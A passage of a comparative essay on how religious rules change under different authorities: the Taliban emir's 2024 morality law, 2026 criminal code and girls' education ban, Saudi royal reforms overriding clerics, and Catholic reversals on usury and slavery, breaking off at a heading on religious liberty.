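Inspectors called *muhtasibs* enforce these rules. The law requires them to speak gently, to stay out of private homes in most cases, and to act only on what they can see or hear without investigating. Their penalties rise from advice and warnings to fines and up to three days in jail, after which they can send repeat offenders to court. But Article 24 lets an inspector impose any punishment he "considers appropriate" unless only a court can impose it, which weakens the other limits.

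The last few articles make the emir, Hibatullah, the authorised interpreter. If an inspector faces a situation that no law covers, his superiors must ask the emir for guidance. Article 35 annuls any law that the emir has not approved or published, and any law that differs from this one.

### The 2026 criminal code

Hibatullah signed the emirate's 119-article criminal code for the courts in early January 2026, and officials sent it to the provincial courts without announcing it. The code became public because someone in the government leaked it. Rawadari, the Afghan human rights group that issued *Press Release Regarding the Implications of the "Criminal Procedure Code for Courts"* (2026), obtained the leaked copy. It put the Pashto text online on 21 January, according to *The Taliban's New Criminal Regulation Legalizes Slavery, Violence, and Repression of Women* (2026) by GIWPS, an institute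 at Georgetown University. The justice ministry published the code in its Official Gazette only in the spring.

Islamic criminal law has three kinds of punishment. Jurists consider *hudud* penalties fixed by the Quran or the Prophet's sayings, and *qisas* is retribution for killing or injury. For all other offences, the ruler or judge chooses the punishment, which is called *ta'zir*. The code deals mostly with ta'zir, so the emir set most of its penalties himself. Its footnotes cite Hanafi books to support these penalties.

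Some of the resulting penalties are hard to explain by scripture. A husband who beats his wife badly enough to break a bone or leave a wound or bruise gets 15 days in prison, if the judge accepts her complaint. Clark lists sentences of five months for staging animal fights and two years for leaving the Hanafi school. Insulting "the Imam", whom she takes to be Hibatullah, brings a year in prison and 39 lashes.

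Article 9 varies the punishment by social class. A judge merely tells a religious scholar that he has heard about the offence, while a lower-class offender faces threats and a beating. The Taliban's spokesman, Zabiullah Mujahed, has defended this as a way to deter different people with different penalties.

Article 19 shows the emir's power most clearly. According to UNAMA's *Update on the human rights situation in Afghanistan* (2026), the UN mission's report for January to March, it sets a month in prison for anyone who disobeys the Imam's orders on "Permissible Matters". Permissible matters are acts that sharia neither commands nor forbids. Unlike Khomeini's ruling in Iran, which let the state suspend God's commands, Article 19 lets the emir create new ones where God left people free. An emir could later withdraw such a command without contradicting the Quran or any Hanafi book.

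Hibatullah's two laws also conflict on fines. The 2024 law allows inspectors to impose them, but the 2026 code rules them out as a ta'zir punishment. The difference may be deliberate, since the code is for judges, but it suggests that Hanafi fiqh leaves the emir's jurists more choice than the ministry admitted in its statement.

A decree on divorce from April 2026 shows more clearly that the emirate chose a harsh rule when it had a respectable precedent for a milder one. UNAMA's update for April to June reports that the wife of a missing man must wait until his death is certain and everyone of his generation has died. This is an old Hanafi rule, but later Hanafi scholars found it cruel. In the early 1930s Ashraf Ali Thanawi endorsed the Maliki school's rule, which lets a court end the marriage after a four-year wait. Thanawi was a leading figure in the Deobandi movement, whose seminaries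 trained many of the Taliban's scholars.

### The ban on girls' education

The Taliban reopened secondary schools for boys in September 2021 but not for girls. The education ministry promised that girls would return on 23 March 2022, then sent them home within hours of their arrival. In December 2022 the government banned women from universities, and two years later it banned them from medical training. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, estimates that 2.2 million girls and women have lost access to secondary and higher education. No women were among the 120,000 people who took the public universities' entrance examinations in May and June 2026.

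The Taliban have mostly described the ban as a suspension. In March 2022 the ministry said schools would stay closed until it had a plan that fitted sharia and Afghan culture. Nadeem defended the university ban on state television by complaining that men and women were mixing, that female students dressed improperly, and that some had travelled to university without a male relative. He also thought subjects such as engineering and agriculture did not suit Afghan women. *General situation under Taliban rule*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), summarises the official position as protecting women's rights in line with sharia and Afghan norms.

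These objections concern the conditions of study, and the government could meet most of them by separating the sexes, hiring women to teach, setting a dress code and providing transport. Many Afghan schools were already single-sex, and universities had introduced separate classes before the ban. More than four years after the promised reopening, the Taliban have not published a plan or a date.

Some senior Taliban have a more basic objection. Abdul Hakim Haqqani, the chief justice, published a book in 2022, with Hibatullah's endorsement, in which he ranked religious study above modern subjects and preferred that women learn at home from relatives. If Hibatullah shares these views, no arrangement of buildings and timetables would satisfy him.

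Muslim authorities elsewhere rejected the ban almost unanimously. Ahmed al-Tayeb, who heads al-Azhar in Cairo, said in December 2022 that it contradicted sharia, because Islam calls on both men and women to seek knowledge. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Turkey criticised it, and Turkey's foreign minister called it neither Islamic nor humane. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, whose members are 57 mostly Muslim states, sent scholars to Afghanistan to argue against it.

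Taqi Usmani, one of Pakistan's most senior Deobandi scholars, wrote to Hibatullah in 2022 urging him to open girls' schools. The Taliban could not dismiss him as an outsider to their tradition, as they could many of the other critics.

Taliban officials have objected too. In January 2025 Sher Mohammad Abbas Stanikzai, then deputy foreign minister, said at a graduation ceremony that there was no excuse for the ban and that it reflected the leaders' personal choice, not sharia. He left for the United Arab Emirates soon afterwards, amid reports that Hibatullah had ordered his arrest, though Stanikzai cited his health. Deobandi scholars who belong to the Taliban or are close to them have continued the discussion more quietly, and CPI-Geneva's *Monthly Afghanistan News Roundup* (2026) covers their debates over education and other policies.

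Afghans with less protection take larger risks. Morality and intelligence officials arrested three media workers in July 2025 and accused them of promoting women's education, among other things. Courts had sentenced two of them to prison by the end of the year.

### Scripture, custom or one man's authority

Scripture alone cannot explain the Taliban's ban on secondary school for girls. Muslims everywhere share the same Quran, yet every other Muslim-majority country lets girls attend secondary school, including Turkey and Pakistan, where the Taliban's Hanafi school of law also prevails. The Taliban's 2024 morality law covers beards, neckties and games with walnuts, but does not forbid girls' schooling. Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh) does give the Taliban a reason to separate girls from unrelated men after puberty, which may be why the ban begins after the sixth grade, but girls could be taught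 separately in girls' schools.

Custom explains more of the ban on girls' secondary schooling, though less than the Taliban suggest. Many Taliban leaders come from the conservative rural south, where many families kept older girls at home long before 2021. But millions of Afghan girls went to school under the republic. In a 2025 UN Women survey, about nine in ten Afghans thought it important for girls to continue beyond primary school. Respondents living under Taliban rule had little reason to exaggerate their support for girls' education.

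The remaining explanation for the ban is Hibatullah's own authority, and the events of March 2022 are the best evidence for it. The education ministry had prepared to open the schools to older girls but reversed its decision on the day they were due to open, after the leadership met in Kandahar. Ministers who disagreed have not been able to change the policy since. If schooling for older girls counts as a permissible matter under Article 19, the emir can forbid it simply because he thinks a ban is best.

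The ban may be hard to reverse even though it depends on one man. Hibatullah has shown no sign of changing his mind, despite objections from Muslim governments and the warrants that the International Criminal Court issued for him and Haqqani in July 2025 on charges of persecution. His death could matter more, since the emirate has no constitution to bind the next emir. But Haqqani and Nadeem hold similar views, and Hibatullah has had years to promote people who agree with him. The ban also reduces the number of women qualified to teach, which would slow its reversal.

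### The first emirate and the second

The Taliban first ruled from Kabul between 1996 and 2001 under Mullah Omar. They banned television, music and photographs of living beings, closed girls' schools and barred most women from work. Then, too, officials called the closures temporary and promised to reopen the schools when security and money allowed. The schools were still closed when the Taliban lost power.

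The second emirate began more leniently than the first. Television stations stayed on the air, and Taliban fighters and ministers posed for photographs that their predecessors would have forbidden. Girls could attend primary school openly across the country. The new government also sought foreign contact much more actively. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had recognised the first emirate. Since returning to power, the Taliban have sent diplomats to many capitals, and Russia recognised their government in July 2025.

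Some of this leniency was only a pause in enforcement. The 2024 law once again prohibits news organisations from publishing pictures of living things, and officials have applied it province by province. Around mid-June 2026, Hibatullah forbade officials to use smartphones. Some offices confiscated and destroyed their employees' phones, but UNAMA found that others banned them only during work. The government's chief spokesman kept posting on X. Iran's hijab patrols followed a similar pattern.

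Public executions and floggings have also returned. The courts have put 12 people to death for murder since 2021. They report settling another 1,121 murder cases by mediation, which Islamic law permits when the victim's family agrees.

In other ways the second emirate is stricter, or at least more thorough. Omar was fighting a civil war, never controlled the whole country and considered himself a fairly junior scholar. Hibatullah took over a working state at peace, and he signs as "Sheikh of the Quran and Hadith". Clark thinks this makes him more confident of his right to legislate, and his orders reach further into daily life than Omar's did.

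EUAA's *Issued instructions* lists several Taliban instructions from 2025. One banned chess, and another regulated poetry, reportedly restricting love poems and criticism of the emir. Universities had to drop 18 subjects and remove 680 books, including many by women.

### Enforcement in 2026

UNAMA monitors arrests and punishments every quarter. Its figures for the first half of 2026 are minimums, because they include only cases its staff could document.

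| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary arrests and detentions by morality officials | 336 | 389 |
| Ill-treatment by morality officials | 59 | 65 |
| People receiving corporal punishment from the courts | 312 | 137 |

The fall in corporal punishment may be smaller than it looks. On 22 April the supreme court stopped announcing floggings, and UNAMA learned that some provincial courts were still flogging people, in front of a few officials instead of a crowd. Most of the morality arrests were for women's dress, men's beards and haircuts, or music.

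Enforcement varies by region. In the western city of Herat, inspectors insist on the *chador*, a full-body cloak, and arrested at least 30 women over their dress between 6 and 8 June. In Uruzgan province, inspectors told a health centre not to treat women who came without a male relative. Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan Taliban assault on rights deepens 5 years on* (2026) describes how morality police have also raided workplaces and watched public spaces. Kabul's police have a network of surveillance cameras. Half of the women UN Women interviewed leave home only once or twice a month.

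The inspectors often punish men to control women. In Logar province in May, they warned a woman who was buying groceries alone, but slapped and detained the shopkeeper. Community elders got him released after a few hours, once he had signed a promise not to serve unaccompanied women again. Elders won a similar release in Badakhshan in June. Local pressure can soften a punishment, but it did not change the rule in either case.

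### The Kabul conference of November 2026

In November 2026 the government tried to give Hibatullah's decrees a more durable religious standing. *Kabul University Closes for Meeting on Taliban Leader's Decrees* (Rahmati, 2026) reports that the university suspended classes for five days to host a conference about the decrees. More than 1,000 scholars, lecturers and officials attended the opening on 16 November, according to Pajhwok's *Kabul conference stresses strengthening Islamic system, enforcing Sharia* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Afghanistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had held a conference on the scholarly value of a book by Hibatullah.

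Hibatullah travelled to Kabul, where he told the audience that nobody could implement sharia without the emirate, according to Pajhwok's *IEA leader stresses unity, protection of Islamic system* (2026). The scholars gave him the title *Sheikh-ul-Islam*, which Muslim states have traditionally reserved for a leading religious authority. Until then, he had claimed obedience mainly as a ruler. The title supports a claim that he is also right about religion. Mojtaba Khamenei's supporters in Iran similarly sought a higher clerical rank for him after he took office.

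A hostile commentary in the Afghan press, *شاه هبةالله* (2026), argues that the organisers wanted to make political opposition look like opposition to Islam and to bind rival Taliban factions to the emir. It adds that the hundreds of papers scholars prepared on his decrees could later be used as teaching material and to justify government policy.

The commentator is guessing at motives, but fiqh does accumulate in roughly this way. The 2026 code cites Ibn Abidin, a Syrian jurist who wrote a commentary on an earlier commentary, and his opinions are still influential about two centuries later. Hibatullah's decrees might gain similar authority if enough scholars taught and cited them after his death.

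The conference could not achieve this by itself. Hibatullah governs the scholars who praised him, and his code punishes people who insult him, so their endorsement is weak evidence of what they believe. Deobandi scholars in Pakistan and India are free to ignore his title. A future emir could also reopen girls' schools without repealing any article of the virtue law. But if Afghan seminaries spend the next decade teaching the decrees as sound Hanafi scholarship, that emir would have to tell the clerics trained there that a Sheikh-ul-Islam had been wrong.

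## Saudi Arabia: a monarchy that overruled its clerics

The Taliban's emir is both a ruler and a religious scholar. Since the eighteenth century, Saudi Arabia has divided these roles between a royal family, the Al Saud, and the scholars who endorse its rule. When the two have disagreed, the family has usually prevailed. Since 2016 it has dropped several rules that the kingdom's senior clerics had defended for decades, and the clerics have mostly gone along.

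### The bargain with Ibn Abd al-Wahhab

Muhammad ibn Abd al-Wahhab was a preacher from central Arabia who taught that most Muslims of his time had fallen into idolatry, for instance by venerating tombs. His preaching made so many enemies that he needed a ruler's protection. In 1744 or 1745 he found it in al-Diriya, a town ruled by Muhammad bin Saud. According to Fanack, an online chronicle of the region, the ruler's family, the Al Saud, protected the preacher's followers, who gave the family religious and political legitimacy in return. Outsiders call the movement Wahhabism.

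The two sides never wrote this bargain into law. But it gave the clerics broad power over education and justice, according to the South China Morning Post's *House of Saud's partnership with Wahhabi clerics behind rights abuses*. They also supervised public morals through a religious police force, which made shops close at prayer times and kept unrelated men and women apart.

The clerics were the weaker partner when the dynasty's survival was at stake. In 1929 King Abdulaziz, the founder of the modern kingdom, crushed the Ikhwan, Wahhabi tribal fighters who wanted to extend their holy war into British-protected territory. The leading scholars sided with him. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, King Fahd invited American and other foreign troops into the country. The Council of Senior Scholars, the highest religious body, soon issued a fatwa supporting the decision, as Al Fahad recounts in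 the New York University Law Review. In the 1870s, leading Wahhabi scholars had condemned a Saudi ruler for seeking military help from the Ottomans, even though the Ottomans were Muslims.

### Judges without a code

For most of the kingdom's history, judges had no written code for crime, contracts or family disputes. They based their rulings on the Quran, the Prophet's example and the jurisprudence of the Hanbali school, and earlier judgments did not bind them. Two judges could therefore reach opposite decisions on similar facts. Judges had the most discretion over ta'zir offences, where they could decide whether an act was a crime and how severely to punish it.

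The scholars wanted the law to stay uncodified. When King Abdulaziz proposed a code in 1927, they objected, and he gave up the idea. A code would have made the king's text the authority in court, instead of each judge's own interpretation of scripture.

### The Grand Mosque and the turn of 1979

On 20 November 1979 several hundred armed men led by Juhayman al-Utaybi, a former national guardsman, seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca. They proclaimed one of their own members the Mahdi and denounced the Al Saud as corrupt. Islamic law forbids fighting inside the sanctuary, so King Khalid asked the senior scholars for a fatwa permitting an assault. The scholars issued it, and his forces retook the mosque after two weeks.

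The monarchy executed the surviving rebels and adopted part of their programme. It gave the religious police more money and freedom, shut down the few places that showed films, took women off television, and spent more on religious teaching at home and abroad. Iran's revolution that year had also created a rival for leadership of the Muslim world. An AP report in Newsday (2025) links the kingdom's conservative turn to that revolution. The revolt and the revolution came within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

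Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince since 2017, traces the kingdom's extremism to groups that entered it between the 1950s and the 1970s. His account is convenient for the dynasty, but it omits how strict the country already was. Even before 1979, women could not drive, the state did not open schools for girls until 1960, and clerics had run the courts for generations.

The 1979 turn was itself a revision. The rulers made the rules stricter without new scripture, just as their successors could later relax them.

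### The abolition of slavery in 1962

The Quran regulates slavery but does not forbid it. It recommends freeing slaves as a good deed and requires it as atonement for certain sins. Classical jurists allowed Muslims to own the children of slaves and people captured in a lawful war. A Muslim government that abolished slavery was therefore banning something its scripture permitted.

Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in stages. King Abdulaziz banned the import of slaves, and the official gazette published a notice on the subject in May 1937, according to *Girls’ Education Began Under King Saud*, which reproduces a statement by a Saudi historical foundation. The government later banned buying and selling slaves inside the country. In November 1962 Crown Prince Faisal, who was also prime minister, announced that all slaves were free.

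The announcement was the last item in a ten-point reform programme, which Alfaisal's *King Faisal bin Abdulaziz* gives in full. Its religious argument was that sharia encourages Muslims to free slaves, and that slavery as it existed in 1962 no longer met many of the conditions under which Islam had allowed it. Most slaves in Arabia were victims of kidnappers and traders, or descendants of those victims, and few if any had been captured in lawful wars. Faisal could therefore abolish slavery without saying that scripture had been wrong to permit it. The state also promised to compensate owners who could prove a claim, which made resistance less likely.

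The programme also gave a more general reason for change. Its fourth point says that the texts of the Quran and the Sunna are finished while human circumstances keep developing, so the state needs scholars to find new answers. It proposed a council of twenty jurists to examine questions the state sent them and "remove obstacles that hinder sound progress". The scholars would thus help with changes the government wanted.

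Faisal was under pressure from several directions, all of them outside the clergy. In September 1962 army officers overthrew the monarchy in neighbouring Yemen, and Egypt sent troops to support them. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had long mocked the Saudi royals as backward. Anti-slavery campaigners were pressing the issue at the United Nations, and *Slavery in Saudi Arabia*, an encyclopaedia article, says that President John F. Kennedy's wish to strengthen the UN helped their campaign. Faisal met Kennedy in Washington a month before the announcement. It isn't clear which pressure mattered most.

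Saudis still argue about who deserves credit for abolishing slavery. The foundation's statement, also carried in *King Abdulaziz Foundation*, corrected articles about a 2008 conference on Faisal. It traced abolition to Abdulaziz, the founding king, and noted that Faisal had spoken on behalf of his elder brother, King Saud. All three were royals, and the statement does not present abolition as the religious scholars' idea.

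Abolition has lasted for more than sixty years, but some clerics never gave up the doctrine behind slavery. In 2003 Saleh al-Fawzan, then a member of the Council of Senior Scholars, said "Slavery is a part of Islam", according to Newsday. He has been the kingdom's grand mufti, its highest religious official, since October 2025. Faisal's argument is compatible with this view because it rests on how people had become slaves and does not condemn slavery itself.

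Faisal's other promises fared less well. The same programme said that a basic law setting out citizens' rights, including freedom of expression within Islamic limits, would appear soon, but the government did not issue the Basic Law until thirty years later. Freeing the slaves had cost the monarchy money, but a real bill of rights would have reduced its power.

### The reforms since 2016

King Salman took the throne in January 2015, and his son Mohammed quickly became the kingdom's dominant figure. The main changes to religious rules came between 2016 and 2022.

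| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | The religious police lose the power to pursue and arrest people |
| April 2018 | A commercial cinema opens in Riyadh, the first in more than 35 years |
| June 2018 | Women begin to drive legally, nine months after a royal decree |
| August 2019 | Women aged 21 and over gain the right to a passport and to travel without a male guardian's consent |
| April 2020 | The supreme court tells judges to stop imposing flogging for ta'zir offences |
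| March 2022 | The government issues the country's first written family law |

Much of the motive was economic. The government wanted to depend less on oil, and it needed foreign companies, tourists and working women to do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) found that officials curbed the religious police partly because public arrests might deter foreign businesses. The officials also wanted to distance Saudi Islam from that of armed groups such as Islamic State, which claimed to run a more authentic Islamic state.

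Daily life changed a great deal. The Conversation's *Saudi reforms are softening Islam's role* mentions mixed classrooms and all-night desert concerts where men and women dance together. It also reports that the scholars Yasmine Farouk and Nathan Brown call the clerics' declining role a "revolution". Yet the monarchy left the clerical institutions in place, including the religious police, the Council of Senior Scholars and the office of grand mufti.

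The family law is a more mixed reform. Judges used to decide marriage, divorce and custody cases by their personal reading of fiqh, and the law gave women rules they could cite in court. But it also wrote much of the old fiqh into statute. A woman still needs a male guardian to conclude her marriage, a husband may take up to four wives, and a wife can lose her right to financial support if she refuses to live with him without a lawful excuse. Codification made these rules more predictable, but it may also have made them harder for a sympathetic judge to avoid.

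### How the scholars' rulings followed royal policy

For more than thirty years, official fatwas warned women against driving. *State-Sponsored Fatwas in Saudi Arabia* (Alaoudh, 2018) reports that Abdulaziz Al al-Sheikh, then grand mufti, said the disadvantages far outweighed the advantages, and that al-Fawzan warned women against motorcycles too. The royal decree of 26 September 2017 then said that most of the senior scholars considered women's driving permissible in origin. The decree relied on an unpublished fatwa that the Council had drafted for the purpose.

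Alaoudh sees this as blatant manipulation by the state. He has reason to be hostile, since the state arrested his father, the cleric Salman al-Odah, in the same month as the decree. But the sequence of events supports his view. If a new argument had persuaded the scholars, they would have had every reason to publish it.

The wording of the decree also made the change easier. The scholars had mostly opposed women driving because of what they thought it would lead to, such as women mixing with unrelated men. So they could say that driving had always been permissible in itself and that only their estimate of the harm had changed. King Saud had used the scholars' authority in a similar way in 1960, when he presented his decree opening schools for girls as carrying out their wish.

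In January 2017 the grand mufti warned that cinemas would bring immoral films and corrupt the public, but by the end of the year the government had announced that it would license them. In 2016 a fatwa attributed to al-Fawzan banned the mobile game Pokémon Go as gambling. Newsday notes that Saudi Arabia now owns large stakes in Nintendo and in the business that made the game.

The monarchy had tightened its control over fatwas before these reforms began. In 2010 King Abdullah decreed that only the Council of Senior Scholars could issue public fatwas. The decree silenced extremists outside the Council, but also independent scholars who supported elections or civil liberties. Council members could still make extreme statements as long as they stayed loyal. Alaoudh points out that the clerics used the same Quranic verses to urge allegiance to three successive heirs as the king replaced one with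 another.

Some clerics may have obeyed the king out of conviction. The Wahhabi tradition teaches that Muslims owe obedience to a legitimate ruler unless he orders them to sin. A scholar who disapproved of women driving could still think he had no right to resist the king over it. We cannot tell from public statements whether a scholar holds this view or is afraid of prison.

### Mohammed bin Salman's argument about prophetic reports

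In April 2021 the crown prince offered a theory of what religious law can require. Muslims take most of their detailed rules from hadith, reports of what the Prophet said or did. Arab News' *Full Transcript* of the television interview shows him dividing these reports by how they reached later generations:

- **Mutawatir** reports passed from many people to many people at every stage. They are few, and he accepts them as binding.
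- **Ahad** reports depend on a single person at some stage. He thinks they are not compelling unless a clear Quranic text and a clear worldly benefit support them.
- **Khabar** reports have an unknown link in the chain. He says they make up most hadith and that the government should disregard them unless they bring a clear benefit.

In a later interview in the Saudi Gazette, he said there were around 100 mutawatir reports, compared with tens of thousands of khabar reports.

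He concluded from this that the state may not impose a religious penalty without a clear text in the Quran or a mutawatir report, and that it must apply the penalty as the Prophet did. He gave the example of a woman who confessed adultery to the Prophet, who kept sending her away, first to find out whether she was pregnant and later until she had weaned the child. He argued that a state that goes looking for adulterers to punish is therefore not following God's law, and that if God forbade an act but promised punishment for it only in the afterlife, people should leave the punishment to God.

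The crown prince also rejected loyalty to any one school. When asked whether he followed Ibn Abd al-Wahhab, he said that committing to a single scholar amounts to deifying a human being, and that Ibn Abd al-Wahhab would have been the first to object.

The categories come from classical scholarship, but he used them in an unusual way. Jurists have long agreed that mutawatir reports give certainty and ahad reports only probability. Most still held that a reliable ahad report binds believers in practice, and the Hanbali school relied heavily on such reports. Much of traditional fiqh would lose its basis without them. Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia* reports that his interpretation drew criticism online.

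He did not apply his own test strictly. He called it a clear stipulation that a married adulterer should die, but the Quran prescribes lashes for adultery and does not mention death. Jurists take the death penalty from hadith reports that some consider numerous enough to count as mutawatir. The penalty may therefore meet his test, but he did not make that argument. He also said that anyone who adopts an extremist approach is a criminal, even if not a terrorist, and cited sayings of the Prophet against extremism without showing that they were mutawatir.

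In practice, the theory limits clerics more than it limits the king. If few reports are binding and the rest apply only if they are beneficial, someone must decide what is beneficial, and in Saudi Arabia the government decides. The crown prince said openly that he wanted 100 million tourists and more foreign investment. Neither, he said, would come to a country whose laws outsiders could not understand. Khomeini's override gave Iran's leader similar freedom by suspending divine commands, whereas the Saudi argument reduces the number of commands that count as binding.

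### Executions, prisoners and absolute rule

The reforms did not make the state less violent towards people it considers criminals or opponents. It executed 338 people in 2024 and a record 356 in 2025, according to the AFP count in The Standard's *Saudi Arabia sets executions record in 2025, putting 356 people to death* (2026). Of the 2025 executions, 243 were in drug cases. CP24's *Saudi Arabia sets executions record in 2025 putting 356 people to death* (2026) adds that the kingdom had suspended executions for drug offences until late 2022, and that 2025 was the first year it executed more foreigners than Saudis.

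The pace of executions has fallen in 2026. CR Hoy's *Arabia Saudita ejecuta a dos hombres por “terrorismo”* (2026) reports 211 executions by 14 November, including those of 100 Saudis. At that rate the total for the year would be about 240, roughly a third below the record. Executions for terrorism fell from 40 in 2025 to 17.

Drug executions are hard to reconcile with the crown prince's theory. The Quran sets no death penalty for drug smuggling, and judges impose it as ta'zir, a discretionary punishment. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Saudi Arabia 2025* confirms that courts were still passing death sentences for ta'zir offences. Saudi officials could reply that drug smuggling is an ordinary crime, not a religious one, but the death penalty for it would still be the state's choice.

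The authorities have also executed men for acts they allegedly committed as children. They executed Jawad Qureiris, 29, on 14 November. The interior ministry said he had joined a foreign terrorist organisation and shot at security forces. Reprieve, a human rights group in London, said he had taken part in protests at 14 and had confessed under torture. By Reprieve's count, he was the fifth man from the Shia minority executed since August 2025 for alleged offences as a minor linked to the protests of 2011 and 2012. A month before his execution, Human Rights Watch's *Arabie saoudite : Un homme exécuté pour des infractions commises* (2026) reported that the supreme court had upheld a death sentence in another such case.

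The monarchy allowed more social freedom but less political freedom. In May 2018, weeks before women could legally drive, the authorities arrested several of the women who had campaigned for that right, including Loujain al-Hathloul. Clerics who wanted a more democratic kind of reform also suffered, among them Salman al-Odah, who had promoted a 2011 petition asking for elections and the release of people held without trial.

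In 2023 a court sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death for his social media posts. The crown prince called this shameful and blamed "bad laws". But Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Crown Prince Confirms Death Sentence* (2023) points out that in 2017, after he rose to power, the government reissued the counterterrorism law under which al-Ghamdi was sentenced. An appeal court later reduced the sentence to 30 years in prison.

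### Signs of reversal

In October 2025 the king appointed al-Fawzan grand mufti on the crown prince's recommendation. Al-Fawzan was 90 and among the most conservative senior scholars, so the choice looks at first like a step back. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2025) records him calling Shia Muslims "brothers of Satan" and saying that women are weak and cannot manage themselves.

But he is also loyal. L'Orient Today's *Saudi Arabia appoints its new grand mufti, Sheikh Saleh al-Fawzan* (2025) describes him as a classic Wahhabi figure aligned with the authorities. ALQST, a Saudi human rights group, says he has compared critics of officials to the Khawarij, an early sect that Muslims remember as violent rebels. His approval may help the crown prince more than a liberal's would, because conservative Saudis trust him. There is no sign that the government has restored the religious police's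 power of arrest, closed cinemas or stopped women from driving since he took office.

War could change the monarchy's bargain with its clerics. In September 2026, as the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, stepped up attacks on Saudi cities and oil facilities, al-Fawzan told soldiers that defending the country was among the greatest duties. Naharnet's *Top religious figure urges Saudi troops to be ready* (2026) calls this a rare intervention by a cleric who usually avoids politics. The monarchy also turned to its scholars in 1979 and 1990. After 1979 it rewarded conservatives with stricter rules, but it has made no comparable concession so far in 2026.

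### Which rules fell, and who wanted them gone

Saudi Arabia shows that a ruler who controls the clerics can remove long-standing religious rules within a few years. But most of the rules removed after 2016 had little direct support in scripture. No verse forbids women to drive or people to watch films. The monarchy has been more careful where the Quran is explicit. Men may still have several wives, sons still inherit twice as much as daughters, and Muslims still may not drink alcohol.

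The abolition of slavery is stronger evidence, since the Quran plainly allows slavery. But the Quran never commands it, so an owner who freed his slaves disobeyed no verse. Bank interest comes closer to an open conflict with the text. The Quran condemns *riba*, which most jurists take to include interest, but Saudi banks have charged interest for decades under financial rules that the monarchy kept away from the religious courts. The monarchy did this quietly, without announcing that the prohibition had lapsed.

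All of these changes also required a ruler who wanted them. Faisal wanted to protect the dynasty, and Mohammed bin Salman wanted investment. If a future king believed that women should not drive, the clerics' weakness would not help women. He would inherit the new written codes, the monopoly on fatwas and the power to appoint the scholars, and could use them to tighten the rules as quickly as his predecessor relaxed them. No independent scholar could lawfully issue a public fatwa against him.

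Economic need might not change such a king's mind either. Hibatullah governs a far poorer country than Saudi Arabia was in 2016 and faces much stronger foreign criticism, yet he keeps girls out of secondary school.

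## The Catholic and Latter-day Saint churches: changes to doctrines held to be divine

The Catholic Church and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormons) have both abandoned important teachings. Neither has a king above its clergy who can drop a religious rule and leave scholars to justify the change, as a Saudi king can, so the leaders who abandon a teaching hold the same offices as the men who once attributed it to God. Catholic leaders have usually taken centuries and denied that they were reversing anything, while Latter-day Saint leaders have announced changes within days as new instructions from God.

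### The Papal States

The popes began to rule much of central Italy in the eighth century. Cardinals elected the pope, who governed as an absolute monarch, and clerics held most of the senior posts. In *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine*, the American judge and historian John Noonan (1999) notes that the papal government executed both brigands and heretics.

Religious law could also separate children from their parents. In 1858 papal police in Bologna took six-year-old Edgardo Mortara from his Jewish parents because a Catholic servant had secretly baptised him, and the church required baptised children to be raised as Christians. Pope Pius IX refused to return him, despite protests from abroad.

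Clerical rule ended when Italian troops captured Rome in September 1870. After that, popes no longer had a large population to police, which probably made it easier for them to change their teaching on heresy and punishment.

### Four changes and their dates

The time each change took depends on which documents one counts, because the church seldom marked the start or end of a teaching clearly. These are reasonable choices:

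| Subject | Earlier position | Later position | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending at interest | 1139: a church council condemns it as a sin | 1830: Rome tells confessors to leave lenders alone | 691 |
| Slavery | 1452: Nicholas V lets Portugal enslave non-Christians | 1888: Leo XIII condemns slavery | 436 |
| Religious liberty | 1864: Pius IX condemns it | 1965: the Second Vatican Council declares it a right | 101 |
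| Death penalty | 1566: the Roman Catechism accepts it as lawful | 2018: Francis declares it "inadmissible" | 452 |

### Lending at interest

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of Catholic bishops, declared that both the Old and New Testaments condemned usury. Usury then meant any profit on a loan, however low the rate. Pope Urban III traced the ban to Luke 6:35, where Jesus tells his followers to lend "hoping nothing thereby". A lender had to return the interest before a priest could forgive him.

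Traders found the rule unworkable. When the preacher Bernardino of Siena denounced usury in 1425, people told him their city could not exist without it. In the sixteenth century, theologians at Tübingen defended a way round the ban. An investor could join a partnership, which the church allowed, and buy insurance against losing his money. Together, these gave him much the same return as a loan at interest. Others argued that a lender could charge for the profit he would have made by investing the money elsewhere.

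Popes issued several bulls (formal decrees) against these devices, but Noonan finds that the theologians prevailed. Benedict XIV restated the ban in 1745, but by then the exceptions had left little of it to enforce. By the nineteenth century Church officials in Rome were telling confessors not to disturb people who made money by lending, though no pope had announced that the ban was over, and none did later.

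### Slavery

The New Testament tells slaves to obey their masters, and Augustine, the most influential theologian of the early Western church, wrote that Christ had not freed men from being slaves. CAPP-USA, a Catholic organisation that promotes the church's social teaching, acknowledges that Pope Nicholas V's bulls of 1452 and 1455 authorised the Portuguese crown to make war on Muslims and pagans and reduce them to perpetual servitude. In 1537 Paul III declared that nobody should deprive Indigenous Americans of their liberty or property.

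Pope Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839, calling it "inhuman", according to the National Catholic Reporter. But the bishop of Charleston, John England, assured the US secretary of state that the condemnation did not apply to buying and selling slaves within the United States. As late as 1866, the Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal department, ruled that slavery was not contrary to natural or divine law.

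Leo XIII condemned slavery 22 years later, just after Brazil became the last major country to abolish it. He said that the church had always opposed slavery in principle and had worked patiently to end it. The historian John McGreevy, writing in Commonweal, calls that argument a "theological sleight of hand". In 1993 John Paul II listed slavery among acts that are "intrinsically evil", meaning wrong always and everywhere, but he did not explain why earlier popes had allowed it.

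Leo XIV went further in May 2026. In *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine), he apologised for popes' own part in legitimising slavery. No pope had publicly acknowledged this before, according to *Pope Leo XIV makes historic apology for Holy See's own role* (Winfield and Santalucia, 2026). Leo admitted that the church had taken eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery was incompatible with human dignity, but maintained that it had affirmed that dignity all along.

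### Religious liberty

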